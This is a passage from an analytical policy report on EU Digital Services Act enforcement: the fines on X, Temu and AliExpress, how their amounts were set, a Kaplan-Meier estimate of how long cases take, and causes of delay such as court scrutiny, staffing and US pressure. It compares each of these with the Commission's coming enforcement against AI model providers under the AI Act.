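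These shares are estimates, because X Holdings' turnover is blacked out in the version of the X decision that a committee of the US House of Representatives released in January 2026. But the decision states that the three fines together do not exceed 6 percent of that turnover, so the turnover must have been at least 2 billion euros. The largest single fine, 45 million euros, was therefore at most 38 percent of its ceiling, and far less if the turnover of Musk's other companies counts. If X ignored the decision, the maximum daily penalty the Commission could impose would be at least 274,000 euros.

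The Temu figure is its parent company's 2024 turnover, but the relevant year for a fine in 2026 is 2025. The Commission's announcement does not give the turnover it used. Alibaba's revenue comes from *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine*, an article on the Italian news site Startmag, which called the fine negligible for the group. Alibaba's financial year ends in March, so the relevant year may differ slightly from the one Startmag used, but the fine's share of revenue would hardly change.

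### How the Commission chose the amounts

The DSA requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach. The X decision shows in the most detail how the Commission applied these factors. The Commission has since published the decision, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*.

| X's breach | Fine | How the Commission rated its nature |
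|---|---|---|
| Selling "verified" checkmarks that misled users | €45 million | Particularly serious |
| An advertising archive that was hard to search and incomplete | €35 million | At least serious |
| Denying researchers access to public data | €40 million | At least serious |

The Commission fined X most for the checkmarks because they deceived users directly, while the other breaches mainly harmed researchers and regulators. It also took into account that X had about 109 million monthly users in the EU at the time of the preliminary findings, more than twice the threshold for designation. The breaches had lasted at least 27 months, which the Commission considered a medium duration. It noted that X may have profited from them, for instance by selling the checkmarks. X had no earlier DSA breaches, and the Commission found no aggravating circumstances.

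The Commission counted in X's favour that the DSA was new and that this was its first non-compliance decision under the law. X had argued that it should not be fined at all, because the rules were new and vague and no court had interpreted them. The Commission replied that accepting this argument would in effect postpone the law, and that a large company with legal advisers must study new duties before they apply.

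Nobody outside the Commission can work out how large the discount was. For antitrust fines, the Commission's guidelines start from a share of the sales that the breach affected and multiply it by the number of years. The Commission had no such guidelines for the DSA, so it listed the factors it had considered and stated the fines. X.AI Holdings argues in its appeal that the calculation used the wrong parameters and did not account for the novelty of the case.

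*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the announcement of the second fine, explains the amount by the nature of the breach, the number of affected users and the duration. The Commission called a poor risk assessment a particularly serious breach. Temu had described the risks of online shopping in general instead of those on its own site, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The announcement does not mention novelty, but the Commission may still have considered it, since a press release leaves out most of the reasoning.

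AliExpress received the highest fine of the three. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company neither properly assessed the risks of illegal products nor took effective measures against them. The breaches lasted until at least June 2025. PPC Land reports that novelty was one of several mitigating circumstances. AliExpress told Jahangir's publication that the fine was disproportionate and ignored the improvements it had made. DW reports that the company plans to appeal.

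The number of users alone does not explain the differences. X's fine comes to roughly 1.10 euros for each of its 109 million users, and AliExpress's to 2.85 euros for each of its 193 million. The second failure and the financial size of the Alibaba group probably explain part of the gap, but the published reasons are not detailed enough for a more precise answer.

The first companies that the Commission fines as model providers can also expect a reduction because the rules are new. AliExpress still received one nearly three years after the DSA's duties began for the largest platforms. But its breaches dated from the first two of those years, so the Commission may have based the reduction on when the breaches happened rather than when it reached its decision. On that reasoning, a model provider could claim a reduced fine, but not an exemption, for conduct up to about August 2027.

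Under Article 101, the Commission must also take account of commitments made in codes of practice. A provider that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could therefore ask for a lower fine. But the article doesn't require these commitments to count in the provider's favour, and the Commission might consider a signatory that knowingly broke them more blameworthy than a company that never signed.

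### Whether the lower ceiling matters

Halving the DSA's 6 percent ceiling would not have changed the fines for Temu and AliExpress. AliExpress's fine was about 0.45 percent of Alibaba's revenue. For a model provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the same share would be 90 million. The maximum would be 600 million under the AI Act and 1.2 billion under the DSA. As long as the Commission sets fines this far below the maximum, the ceiling matters less than how severely the Commission chooses to fine.

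If the same provider earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, it makes about 333 million euros there each month. An order taking all its models off the EU market would cost it more in lost sales than the maximum fine in less than two months. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal therefore makes up for much of the difference between the ceilings, but only in cases serious enough for it to use that power.

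Many breaches, such as reporting an incident ten days late, would hardly justify the Commission withdrawing a model. Withdrawal would also do little about copies already downloaded or a dangerous test inside a laboratory. In these cases a fine is the main penalty, so its size matters more.

The ceiling also matters if a company gains a lot from breaking the rules. If the provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros cuts its safety tests short to release a model two months before a rival, and the head start raises its sales by a fifth for those two months, it earns about 667 million euros extra. The maximum fine for a single breach under the AI Act would leave it with a gain, before costs, while the DSA's maximum would not. The Commission might also never find out, and a fine that only takes away the profit does not deter a company that expects to escape it half the time.

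This is the strongest argument for a higher ceiling. It depends on the Commission being willing to impose fines close to the maximum, and none of its DSA fines suggests that it is. But a first decision is a poor guide to later ones, because repeat offenders will not be able to argue that the law is new. The DSA also requires the Commission to consider recurrence, a factor that Article 101 of the AI Act does not list.

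The Commission can also have trouble collecting a fine. It can enforce its decisions through national courts in the EU, and under the 2026 implementing regulation it has five years to collect a fine from a model provider after the decision becomes final. A higher ceiling would not help it collect from a developer with no money or property in the EU.

### How the EU courts can change a fine

Article 81 of the DSA and Article 101(5) of the AI Act give the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. The judges can set a different amount even if the Commission made no legal error in setting the original one.

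In practice, courts reduce fines mostly when part of the Commission's case fails. In 2022 the General Court rejected part of an antitrust decision on Google's Android system and reduced the fine from 4.34 billion to 4.125 billion euros. The Commission did not have to issue a new decision on the amount.

A company that appeals takes a small risk of paying more, because the court can raise a fine, though it rarely does. In 2007 the same court, under its earlier name, raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF by 54,000 euros, to about 35 million.

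The Commission fined X separately for each breach, so the judges could cancel the 35 million euro fine for the advertising archive and leave the other two in place. If the Commission sets a single fine for several breaches and the judges reject one of its findings, they have to work out how much of the fine was for that breach. This is harder without fining guidelines, because the Commission has not shown how much each factor added. Model providers will have the same reason to ask for a breakdown, since a case about a dangerous incident could easily combine poor tests, weak security and a late report.

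X had three months to pay its fine. A company that appeals must still either pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee for the full amount. After the deadline, interest accrues at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 3.5 percentage points.

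## How long Digital Services Act cases have taken

By 3 December 2026 the Commission had opened 16 formal proceedings under the DSA, sent about 20 sets of preliminary findings and imposed three fines. The fines came between 574 and 858 days after the cases opened. Only two proceedings have ended completely, so most of the evidence on their length comes from cases that are still running.

The European Commission keeps a public list of the platforms it supervises, with the dates of its main steps against each one. It last updated the list on 6 November 2026, and has since sent further findings to Temu and Meta and accepted commitments from Meta.

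### The first requests and the first case

The Commission sent its first request for information, to X, on 12 October 2023, about seven weeks after the extra duties for the largest platforms began. Meta and TikTok received requests on 19 October, and by the end of the year ten services had received at least one. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings, also against X, on 18 December, 67 days after its first request to the company.

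Most later cases took longer to open. The Commission opened cases against TikTok, Temu and AliExpress between 123 and 129 days after its first request to each company, and against Meta after 194 days. The gap was 599 days for Shein, 867 for Snapchat and 1,007 for Booking.com. Some of these early requests probably had little to do with the later case. Booking.com's first request, for example, was one of 17 the Commission sent to different services on the same day in January 2024. Even so, counting a case's duration from its opening can leave out a long period in which the Commission was already asking questions.

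### All 16 proceedings

The table shows the number of days from the opening of each case to any fine or commitments that ended all or part of it, or to 3 December 2026 for cases without such a decision.

| Case | Opened | First preliminary findings | Ending of all or part | Days from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: content, advertising, data access | 18 Dec 2023 | 12 Jul 2024 | Fine, 5 Dec 2025 | 718 |
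| TikTok: design, minors, advertising | 19 Feb 2024 | 15 May 2025 | Commitments, 5 Dec 2025 | 655 |
| AliExpress | 14 Mar 2024 | 18 Jun 2025 | Commitments, 18 Jun 2025; fine, 20 Jul 2026 | 461; 858 |
| TikTok Lite | 22 Apr 2024 | None | Commitments, 5 Aug 2024 | 105 |
| Meta: advertising, political content, reporting tools | 30 Apr 2024 | 24 Oct 2025 | Commitments and two closures, 30 Nov 2026 | 944 |
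| Meta: minors and addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 29 Apr 2026 | None | 931 so far |
| Temu | 31 Oct 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | Fine, 28 May 2026 | 574 |
| TikTok: elections | 17 Dec 2024 | Unclear | None | 716 so far |
| Pornhub | 27 May 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | None | 555 so far |
| Stripchat | 27 May 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | None | 555 so far |
| XNXX | 27 May 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | None | 555 so far |
| XVideos | 27 May 2025 | None listed | None | 555 so far |
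| X: Grok | 26 Jan 2026 | None | None | 311 so far |
| Shein | 17 Feb 2026 | None | None | 289 so far |
| Snapchat | 26 Mar 2026 | None | None | 252 so far |
| Booking.com | 21 Oct 2026 | None | None | 43 so far |

The newest case concerns fraudulent listings and phishing scams on Booking.com, according to the European Commission's *Commission to investigate how Booking.com combats scams and fraud*. The Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat, a pornography site, on the same day it ended the site's designation as a very large platform. The case continued anyway, and the Commission issued preliminary findings ten months later.

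Two entries in the preliminary findings column are uncertain. The Commission's list groups findings by platform, not by case, so it does not show whether TikTok's findings of 24 July 2026 belong to the elections case. It also shows none for XVideos, which may be an omission, because the Commission opened all four pornography cases together and sent findings in the other three on a single day. The list is incomplete for Meta too. It records the July 2026 findings on addictive design under only one of the company's two services, although the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) covers both.

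The preliminary findings total 20 if Facebook and Instagram are counted separately and 16 if each company's findings are counted once per announcement. One announcement can cover several subjects for the same company. In October 2025, for example, Meta received findings on researchers' access to data, its reporting tools and users' appeals, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

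Press reports sometimes give shorter durations. The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations* describes an "18-month investigation", but also says the investigation began in March 2024, 28 months before the fine. The Commission's list records no step against AliExpress in January 2025, 18 months before the fine. The figure may refer to the time up to June 2025, the last month of conduct that the fine covers, although that period is 15 months from the opening or 19 from the first request.

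For Meta's reporting tools, the 944 days end on the date in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission will close these proceedings only after Meta has carried out its promises, for which it has four months, according to *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, a report from the news agency dpa on TechCentral.ie. Counted to the end of those four months, the case would last about 1,064 days. But in the TikTok Lite case, the Commission closed the proceedings in the same decision that made the commitments binding, according to *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Counting to the commitments decision therefore measures both cases the same way.

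### Why the average of finished cases misleads

In the six proceedings that have produced at least one fine or set of commitments, the first such decision came after an average of 576 days. This is a poor estimate of how long a case takes because it excludes cases that have not yet produced a decision, and so overrepresents quick ones.

The average time to a decision was 105 days on 6 August 2024, when TikTok Lite was the only case with a decision. It rose to 485 days by the end of 2025 and to 576 days after Meta's commitments in November 2026. It rose because the longer cases had not had time to finish in 2024, not because the Commission became five times slower. The average still excludes Meta's case on minors, which has run for 931 days without a decision.

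Including the open cases at their current age would make the estimate worse. The average would fall to 514 days, because the Booking.com case, still open after 43 days, would be counted as finished.

### A survival estimate by hand

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the Kaplan-Meier method, published in 1958. It counts each patient for as long as researchers observed them, then removes them from the calculation without assuming what happened next. The DSA calculation likewise counts each open case up to its present age.

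The calculation uses only the days in the table. For each number of days at which a case received its first decision, it takes the cases that had lasted at least that long and finds the share that remained without a decision. Multiplying these shares up to a given day gives the estimated share of all cases that would still have no decision by that day.

Fifteen of the 16 cases lasted at least 105 days, the age at which the TikTok Lite case ended. The other, Booking.com, has reached only day 43. After the TikTok Lite decision, 14 of the 15 cases, or 93 percent, had no decision. The next decision came on day 461, in the AliExpress case. Snapchat, Shein and Grok have not reached that age, so 11 cases remained, and 10 of them had no decision after that day. Multiplying 14/15 by 10/11 gives an estimated 85 percent of cases without a decision after day 461.

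| Day | Case with its first decision | Cases that had lasted this long | Share of them left without a decision | Estimated share of all cases without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | TikTok Lite | 15 | 14/15 | 93% |
| 461 | AliExpress | 11 | 10/11 | 85% |
| 574 | Temu | 6 | 5/6 | 71% |
| 655 | TikTok | 5 | 4/5 | 57% |
| 718 | X | 3 | 2/3 | 38% |
| 944 | Meta, reporting tools | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

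The estimated median time to a first decision is 718 days, or about two years, which is nearly five months longer than the average for finished cases.

The estimate falls to zero in the last row because only one case was left in the calculation at 944 days, and it got a decision then. This does not mean that every case gets a decision within 944 days. Meta's case on minors still had no decision when it dropped out of the calculation at 931 days, and another 13 days without one would have kept the estimate above zero.

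The margin of error is wide. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for this method, adds up one term for each decision so far. With one decision at a time, each term is 1 divided by the number of cases before the decision times the number left after it. Up to day 718 the sum is:

1/(15 × 14) + 1/(11 × 10) + 1/(6 × 5) + 1/(5 × 4) + 1/(3 × 2) = 0.264

Multiplying the estimated share, 0.377, by the square root of 0.264 gives a standard error of 0.194. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the share of cases without a decision after two years could be between zero and 76 percent. A version of the formula that cannot go below zero gives 6 to 71 percent. The median time to a decision could be as low as 574 days, and there are too few data to set an upper limit.

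Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the cases are independent. The same department runs all of them, and the four pornography cases began on the same day. Treating those four as one case lowers the estimate for day 718 only from 38 to 36 percent. The method also assumes that newer cases will proceed like older ones. No case opened since the start of 2025 has produced a decision, so the table does not yet contain the data to test this.

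### Cases that the Commission has split

The Commission has split five of the proceedings, ending some parts while others continued, so a fine or commitments in these cases did not necessarily end the investigation.

| Case | Part that ended | Days | Part still open | Days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Checkmarks, advertising archive, data access: fine | 718 | Illegal content, disinformation, recommendations | 1,081 |
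| TikTok | Advertising archive: commitments | 655 | Design, minors and data access | 1,018 |
| Meta | Reporting tools and appeals: commitments | 944 | Scam advertisements, disinformation, political content | 947 |
| Temu | Risk assessment: fine | 574 | Measures against illegal products | 763 |
| AliExpress | Several transparency and complaint duties: commitments | 461 | None | |
| AliExpress | Illegal products: fine | 858 | None | |

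After nearly three years, the Commission has not decided whether X handled illegal content properly. This is the longest-running investigation under the DSA, and it is part of a case that has already led to a fine.

Parts of the same case can move at very different speeds. In the TikTok case, the Commission sent findings on the advertising archive in May 2025 and accepted commitments on it that December, as European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising* reports. It did not send findings on "rabbit holes", where the app keeps recommending more of the same harmful content, until November 2026, 991 days after the case opened. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers both TikTok's assessment of that risk and its measures against it.

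The Temu case has a similar gap. In November 2026, nearly six months after fining Temu for its risk assessment, the Commission issued preliminary findings on the measures Temu took to reduce the same risk, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu can still reply, so any fine for those measures will come more than two years after the case opened.

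Meta received its findings on scam advertisements only three days after the Commission had accepted its commitments on reporting tools in the same case.

If each part of a case is counted separately, there are 21 parts, seven of which ended in a fine or commitments. The same calculation then gives a median of 944 days instead of 718, and 36 percent of parts end within two years, with an interval of 10 to 63 percent. These estimates depend partly on how finely the cases are divided. For example, the table counts everything still open against X as one part, and dividing it further would make the median longer.

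The Commission also chose which parts to finish first, so the finished parts are not a random sample. Estimates based on them may be too short for the parts still open.

### How long each stage takes

The table gives Kaplan-Meier estimates of the share of cases that reach each stage within one and two years, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Stage | Cases that have reached it | Within one year | Within two years | Median |
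|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preliminary findings | 9 of 15 | 40% (13–68%) | 85% (60–100%) | 451 days |
| First fine or commitments | 6 of 16 | 7% (0–19%) | 62% (24–100%) | 718 days |
| First fine | 3 of 16 | 0% | 29% (0–64%) | Not reached |
| End of the whole case | 2 of 16 | 7% (0–19%) | 7% (0–19%) | Not reached |

The row for preliminary findings leaves out the TikTok Lite case, which ended before the Commission had sent any. The row's median is 451 days with or without the two uncertain entries, XVideos and TikTok, where the Commission may have sent findings in March and July 2026.

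The row for fines counts TikTok Lite as a case that can no longer lead to a fine. No DSA case has produced a fine within a year of opening, but that does not rule out one happening that quickly. Twelve of the proceedings opened more than a year before December 2026. Even if each had a 22 percent chance of a fine within its first year, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 12 produced one.

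### Fines, commitments and closures compared

By 3 December 2026 the Commission had ended cases or parts of cases with three fines, four sets of commitments and two closures without a fine or commitments.

| Type of ending | Number | Days from opening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3 | 574, 718, 858 | 717 |
| Commitments | 4 | 105, 461, 655, 944 | 541 |
| Closure | 2 | 944, 944 | 944 |

Cases that ended in commitments took about six months less on average than those that ended in fines, and nearly all of the difference comes from TikTok Lite. Without it, the average for commitments is 687 days, a month less than for fines. Meta's commitments took longer than any of the three fines. These averages exclude open cases, so they can help compare outcomes but cannot be used to predict how long a new case will take.

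TikTok Lite is also the only case that ended without preliminary findings, which set out the Commission's provisional view. In the other cases that ended in commitments, the company settled after receiving those findings, on the same day (AliExpress), after 204 days (TikTok's advertising archive) or after 402 days (Meta). The Commission imposed the three fines 304, 397 and 511 days after the preliminary findings, at least ten months in each case.

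The two closures, both in the Meta case, are the hardest to interpret. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) does not identify their subject. The Commission's list includes no earlier closure of this kind, so there has been little chance that the Commission would simply drop a case against a company under investigation.

Changes to a service can come well after a decision. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with its decision, 222 days after fining the company. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) covers transparency and researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted Temu's plan 151 days after fining that company. From the opening of each case, acceptance took 940 days for X and 725 for Temu.

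## Why those cases take long, and which causes apply to AI models

The Commission says its DSA cases take long because its decisions have to hold up in court. Its critics blame slow hiring and pressure from the United States. The cases suggest two more causes: officials had to work out what the law's vaguer duties require, and companies offered changes late. Nobody can measure these causes separately, because there are only three fines and several causes slowed each case.

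### Decisions that must survive in court

In January 2025 members of the European Parliament urged Virkkunen to act against X. She promised timely enforcement but also "decisions that stand in court", according to Euronews. In December 2026 the Commission was still answering the charge of hesitancy by saying that it must prove its decisions carefully enough to withstand a challenge, the German news site inSüdthüringen reports.

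The Commission fined the chip maker Qualcomm 997 million euros in a 2018 antitrust decision. The General Court annulled the decision in 2022, partly because officials had not properly recorded meetings and calls with other companies.

Platforms have often sued the Commission. The table shows the status of the main DSA cases in October 2026, based on law professor Steve Peers's list in *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (2026).

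| What the company challenges | Company | General Court | Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation as a very large platform | Zalando | Lost, September 2025 | Appeal pending |
| Designation | Amazon | Lost | Appeals by both sides pending |
| Designation | Stripchat | Lost, October 2026 | None listed |
| Designation | Pornhub, XNXX, XVideos | Pending | |
| Supervisory fee for 2023 | Meta, TikTok | Won, September 2025 | Commission's appeals pending |
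| Supervisory fee for 2024 | Meta, TikTok, Google | Pending | |
| Fine of December 2025 | X, X.AI and Elon Musk | Pending | |

The Commission lost the fee cases because it set out the method for calculating the fee in its decisions on each company, when the DSA required it to use a delegated act, a general rule that Parliament or the member states can block (Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*). The Commission appealed (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*).

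No court has yet ruled on a DSA fine. X's appeal is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement decision to reach the General Court, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The Commission therefore imposed all three fines without knowing how much proof the judges will require.

Defenders of the Commission's careful approach can point to Qualcomm, where poor record-keeping helped to undo years of work. Critics can answer that a careful decision does not prevent a long lawsuit, so slow preparation only adds to the wait. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) notes that Google's final appeal in the Google Shopping antitrust case failed more than seven years after the decision, and that the conduct continued throughout. The steps that protect a decision from a defeat like the one in Qualcomm, such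 as keeping records and hearing the company, do not take years. Gathering evidence takes longer, and the Commission will not know how much of it was necessary until the court rules on X.

A pending appeal does not always delay changes. X replaced the word "verified" on its checkmarks with "premium", and the Commission accepted X's plan for further changes while the appeal was pending, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*.

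The need for proof applies fully to fines on model providers. It may delay them even more than fines under the Digital Services Act, because test results for models are easier to dispute. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice left complex assessments largely to the Commission but required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. A company would use that standard to challenge a test in which its model succeeded once in 20 attempts.

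The fee rulings point to a risk for the AI Act too, because CCIA Europe's main objection to interim measures against models is also that the Commission put them in the wrong type of legal act. The AI Office's preference for dialogue creates another risk. If officials collect evidence from a company like Hugging Face in unrecorded calls, a model provider could cite the Qualcomm judgment against the Office.

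Information requests and tests need much less proof, so the prospect of a lawsuit explains a slow fine better than a slow first question.

### Duties that nobody had defined

The DSA requires a platform to assess its systemic risks "diligently" but does not specify what a diligent assessment contains. Much of the early enforcement was based on this duty. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2025* (2025) counted 17 information requests and seven proceedings under it, which together made up 27 percent of all DSA actions against large technology companies.

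The Commission first fined a company for breaching this duty in May 2026. Virkkunen said that Temu's assessment had no solid evidence behind it and was not comprehensive, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. The AliExpress decision two months later was more precise. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* lists three faults:

- AliExpress did not realistically compare the number of its moderators with their workload.
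- It overlooked that its own recommendations and advertising promoted illegal products.
- It relied on a single metric, which did not measure whether illegal listings appeared or came back in a modified form.

The order of the Commission's decisions fits this explanation. In the X case, it first decided the parts where the DSA's requirements are fairly concrete and left illegal content and disinformation open. However, concrete duties are easier to enforce even under an old law, so the order does not prove that novelty caused the delay. The discounts that X and AliExpress received because the DSA was new do not prove it either, because they concern how much to blame the company, not how long officials needed.

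If novelty was a major cause, later cases should move faster as the Commission reuses its standards. It has started to reuse them. Lewis Silkin reports that in November 2026 the Commission criticised Temu because the number of human moderators had not grown with the number of listings. This is close to the test it had applied to AliExpress four months earlier.

The AI Office starts with more guidance than the DSA teams had, because the code of practice already describes how a developer should assess and reduce systemic risks. Some DSA standards also carry over. For example, if a developer reported how often its model refuses dangerous requests without checking whether reworded requests get through, its assessment would have the same flaw as AliExpress's single metric.

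But novelty will probably last longer for AI models. Online marketplaces face much the same counterfeits and unsafe toys every year, while a new model may have abilities that no earlier assessment covered. The Commission would then have to decide again what an adequate test is. For example, the incidents of summer 2026 raise the question of what precautions a developer must take when it tests an agent that can attack other computers, which no decision or judgment has yet settled.

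### Staff and money

In January 2025 the Commission planned to increase its DSA staff from 150 to 200 by the end of the year, according to Table.Media's *Commission to step up fight against disinformation* (2025). Three months later a spokesperson told Euronews that 127 people were working on the DSA. The two figures probably count different groups. The Commission had hired 51 people in 2024 and was advertising for 60 more, but it admitted that recruitment "took longer than foreseen".

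Money does not seem to have been the main limit on DSA enforcement. Jan Penfrat, a digital-rights campaigner, quoted a Politico report that enforcement in 2025 had cost about 15 million euros less than planned, including about 8 million less for staff. He concluded that the Commission has trouble hiring.

Under the DSA, the largest platforms pay for their own supervision through an annual fee of at most 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. A company with a profit of 10 billion euros pays no more than 5 million. A Euronews report that Zenner and Koomen cite put the fees collected at 58 million euros in March 2025.

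The AI Act has no equivalent fee for model providers. The general EU budget funds the AI Office, so its size depends on annual negotiations between governments and Parliament. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), but that summary mentions no minimum number of staff or new source of income.

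Copying the DSA fee might not solve this, because a fee capped by net income raises nothing from a company that makes a loss, as fast-growing AI developers often do. A fee based on turnover would be more reliable.

The AI Office has grown steadily from a small base. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, according to Voss (2024) in *Getting serious about AI rules*. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200. By July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in June that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds.

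The Office also needs people for its wider powers over AI systems. According to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Office planned in November 2025 to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement. By July 2026 the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, which depended on the 2027 budget.

Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains why hiring is slow. The office's advertised salaries ranged from about 55,000 to 120,000 dollars, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million. Its staff must be EU citizens. Hiring takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime. The UK's AI Security Institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs, had about 250 staff by August 2025, though it does not enforce any law.

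One of the two estimates of how many people the Commission would need comes from Pour Demain. It found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports the figure but does not explain how Pour Demain calculated it.

Zenner and Koomen do show their calculation. They assume ten staff per supervised company, a ratio they take from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, and estimate that 10 to 14 companies would be supervised for AI models and data processing. Fourteen companies would require 140 staff. Their estimate includes some work under data laws, and they do not show that an AI developer needs as many supervisors as a bank. Zenner also works for Voss, who has long called for a larger Office. The two estimates are close but rough.

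The next table compares current staffing with Zenner and Koomen's ratio.

| | DSA | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 127 (April 2025) | 72 in the safety and compliance teams (July 2026) |
| Companies, by Zenner and Koomen's count | 17 to 18 | 10 to 14 |
| Staff per company | About 7 | 5 to 7 |
| Staff needed at ten per company | 180 | 140 |

The staffing gap between the two laws is smaller than the headcounts suggest, although the figure for models is too high because the compliance team also works on other parts of the AI Act. Counting only the safety team, the AI Office has about three or four people per developer.

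The evidence that short staffing delayed the DSA cases is circumstantial. The Commission said in 2025 that it was hiring partly to support its ongoing cases, and the first fine came that December, but the cases had also been running longer by then. A staff shortage would probably matter more for AI models, because few people can design tests for dangerous abilities. Touzet, of SaferAI, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

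### Pressure from the United States

The Trump administration has opposed the EU's digital rules since 2025. Some of the clashes concern the Digital Markets Act (DMA) rather than the DSA.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | After US tariff threats, the Commission delays DMA decisions on Apple and Meta | Zenner and Koomen |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X under the DSA, and Trump calls the fine "censorship" | Gulf News |
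| A few weeks later | The US announces sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton | Gulf News |
| Early 2026 | Commission president Ursula von der Leyen delays a Google Search fine that officials had prepared | Zenner and Koomen |
| July 2026 | The Commission announces a DMA fine of €890 million for Google, and Trump threatens "a very big price" | Soares |
| 24 September 2026 | The US asks the General Court to let it support X's appeal | US Department of Justice |

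The strongest evidence of delay concerns the DMA. Zenner and Koomen write that von der Leyen personally directed the delay of the Google fine. More than 30 civil society organisations protested in May 2026 after reports of the delay. The Commission fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, so the tariff threats postponed those decisions but did not stop them.

There is less evidence about why DSA cases take long. The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) attributed the slow pace partly to the trade negotiations and the war in Ukraine, which made the Commission's position harder. The Commission fined X nine days after that paper appeared. The gap between preliminary findings and fine was longer for X than for Temu or AliExpress, although X's breaches were fairly simple. Political caution could explain the longer gap, but so could the care officials took over the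 first decision under a new law.

Other events suggest the pressure did not stop the DSA cases. The Commission opened the Grok case in January 2026, weeks after the US sanctions, and sent Meta preliminary findings three times that year. When the US asked to join X's appeal, the Commission said it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). The General Court must first decide whether the US has enough interest in the case to take part, according to International Business Times Australia's *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*.

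Political pressure could affect AI cases more than DSA cases, because most of the leading model developers are American, whereas nearly half of the companies that the Commission has designated under the DSA are not, according to Peers. The American argument about censorship would be weak if the Commission ordered a developer to isolate its hacking tests, but the argument about jurisdiction would be stronger. The Justice Department objects that the Commission is reaching American companies outside its territory, and questions how the Commission decides who a service's "provider" is. OpenAI or Anthropic could raise similar objections to questions about tests in American laboratories. However, some American lawmakers want stricter rules after the Hugging Face attack. Soares reports proposals for a "kill switch" that would shut down dangerous models.

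Zenner and Koomen propose moving enforcement of the DSA, the DMA and the rules on AI models to an independent agency. They argue that foreign governments would gain nothing from threats if politicians could not give in to them. The proposal is legally difficult because the Court of Justice allows EU agencies only clearly limited discretion, and judging whether a model poses a systemic risk requires a lot of discretion. Foreign governments could still threaten the lawmakers who write the rules. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2029 whether a separate agency is needed.

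### Companies that wait to make an offer

The Commission told inSüdthüringen that it aims to improve the services, not to hand out fines on principle. Companies therefore know that they can usually settle, and they have reasons to wait. Before the preliminary findings, a company does not know exactly what it must answer. It pays no daily penalty for continuing a suspected breach, and the feature under investigation may be making money.

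Companies have lost little by waiting so far. Meta's commitments on reporting tools came more than a year after the preliminary findings and brought no fine. In the AliExpress case, according to Mondaq, the Commission treated as mitigating the fact that the breaches ran only until June 2025, when it issued its preliminary findings. A company that waits until the findings to change its conduct may still get some credit. TikTok moved much faster in the TikTok Lite case, once the Commission threatened interim measures.

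Defenders of settlements can argue that users get changes a fine would not have brought. Meta must cut the steps for reporting illegal content and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, separate those reports from complaints about its own terms. Critics can reply that users were left with the old reporting tool for two and a half years after the case opened. Zenner and Koomen also argue that "partial compliance" has become the norm, with companies changing just enough to satisfy the letter of the law.

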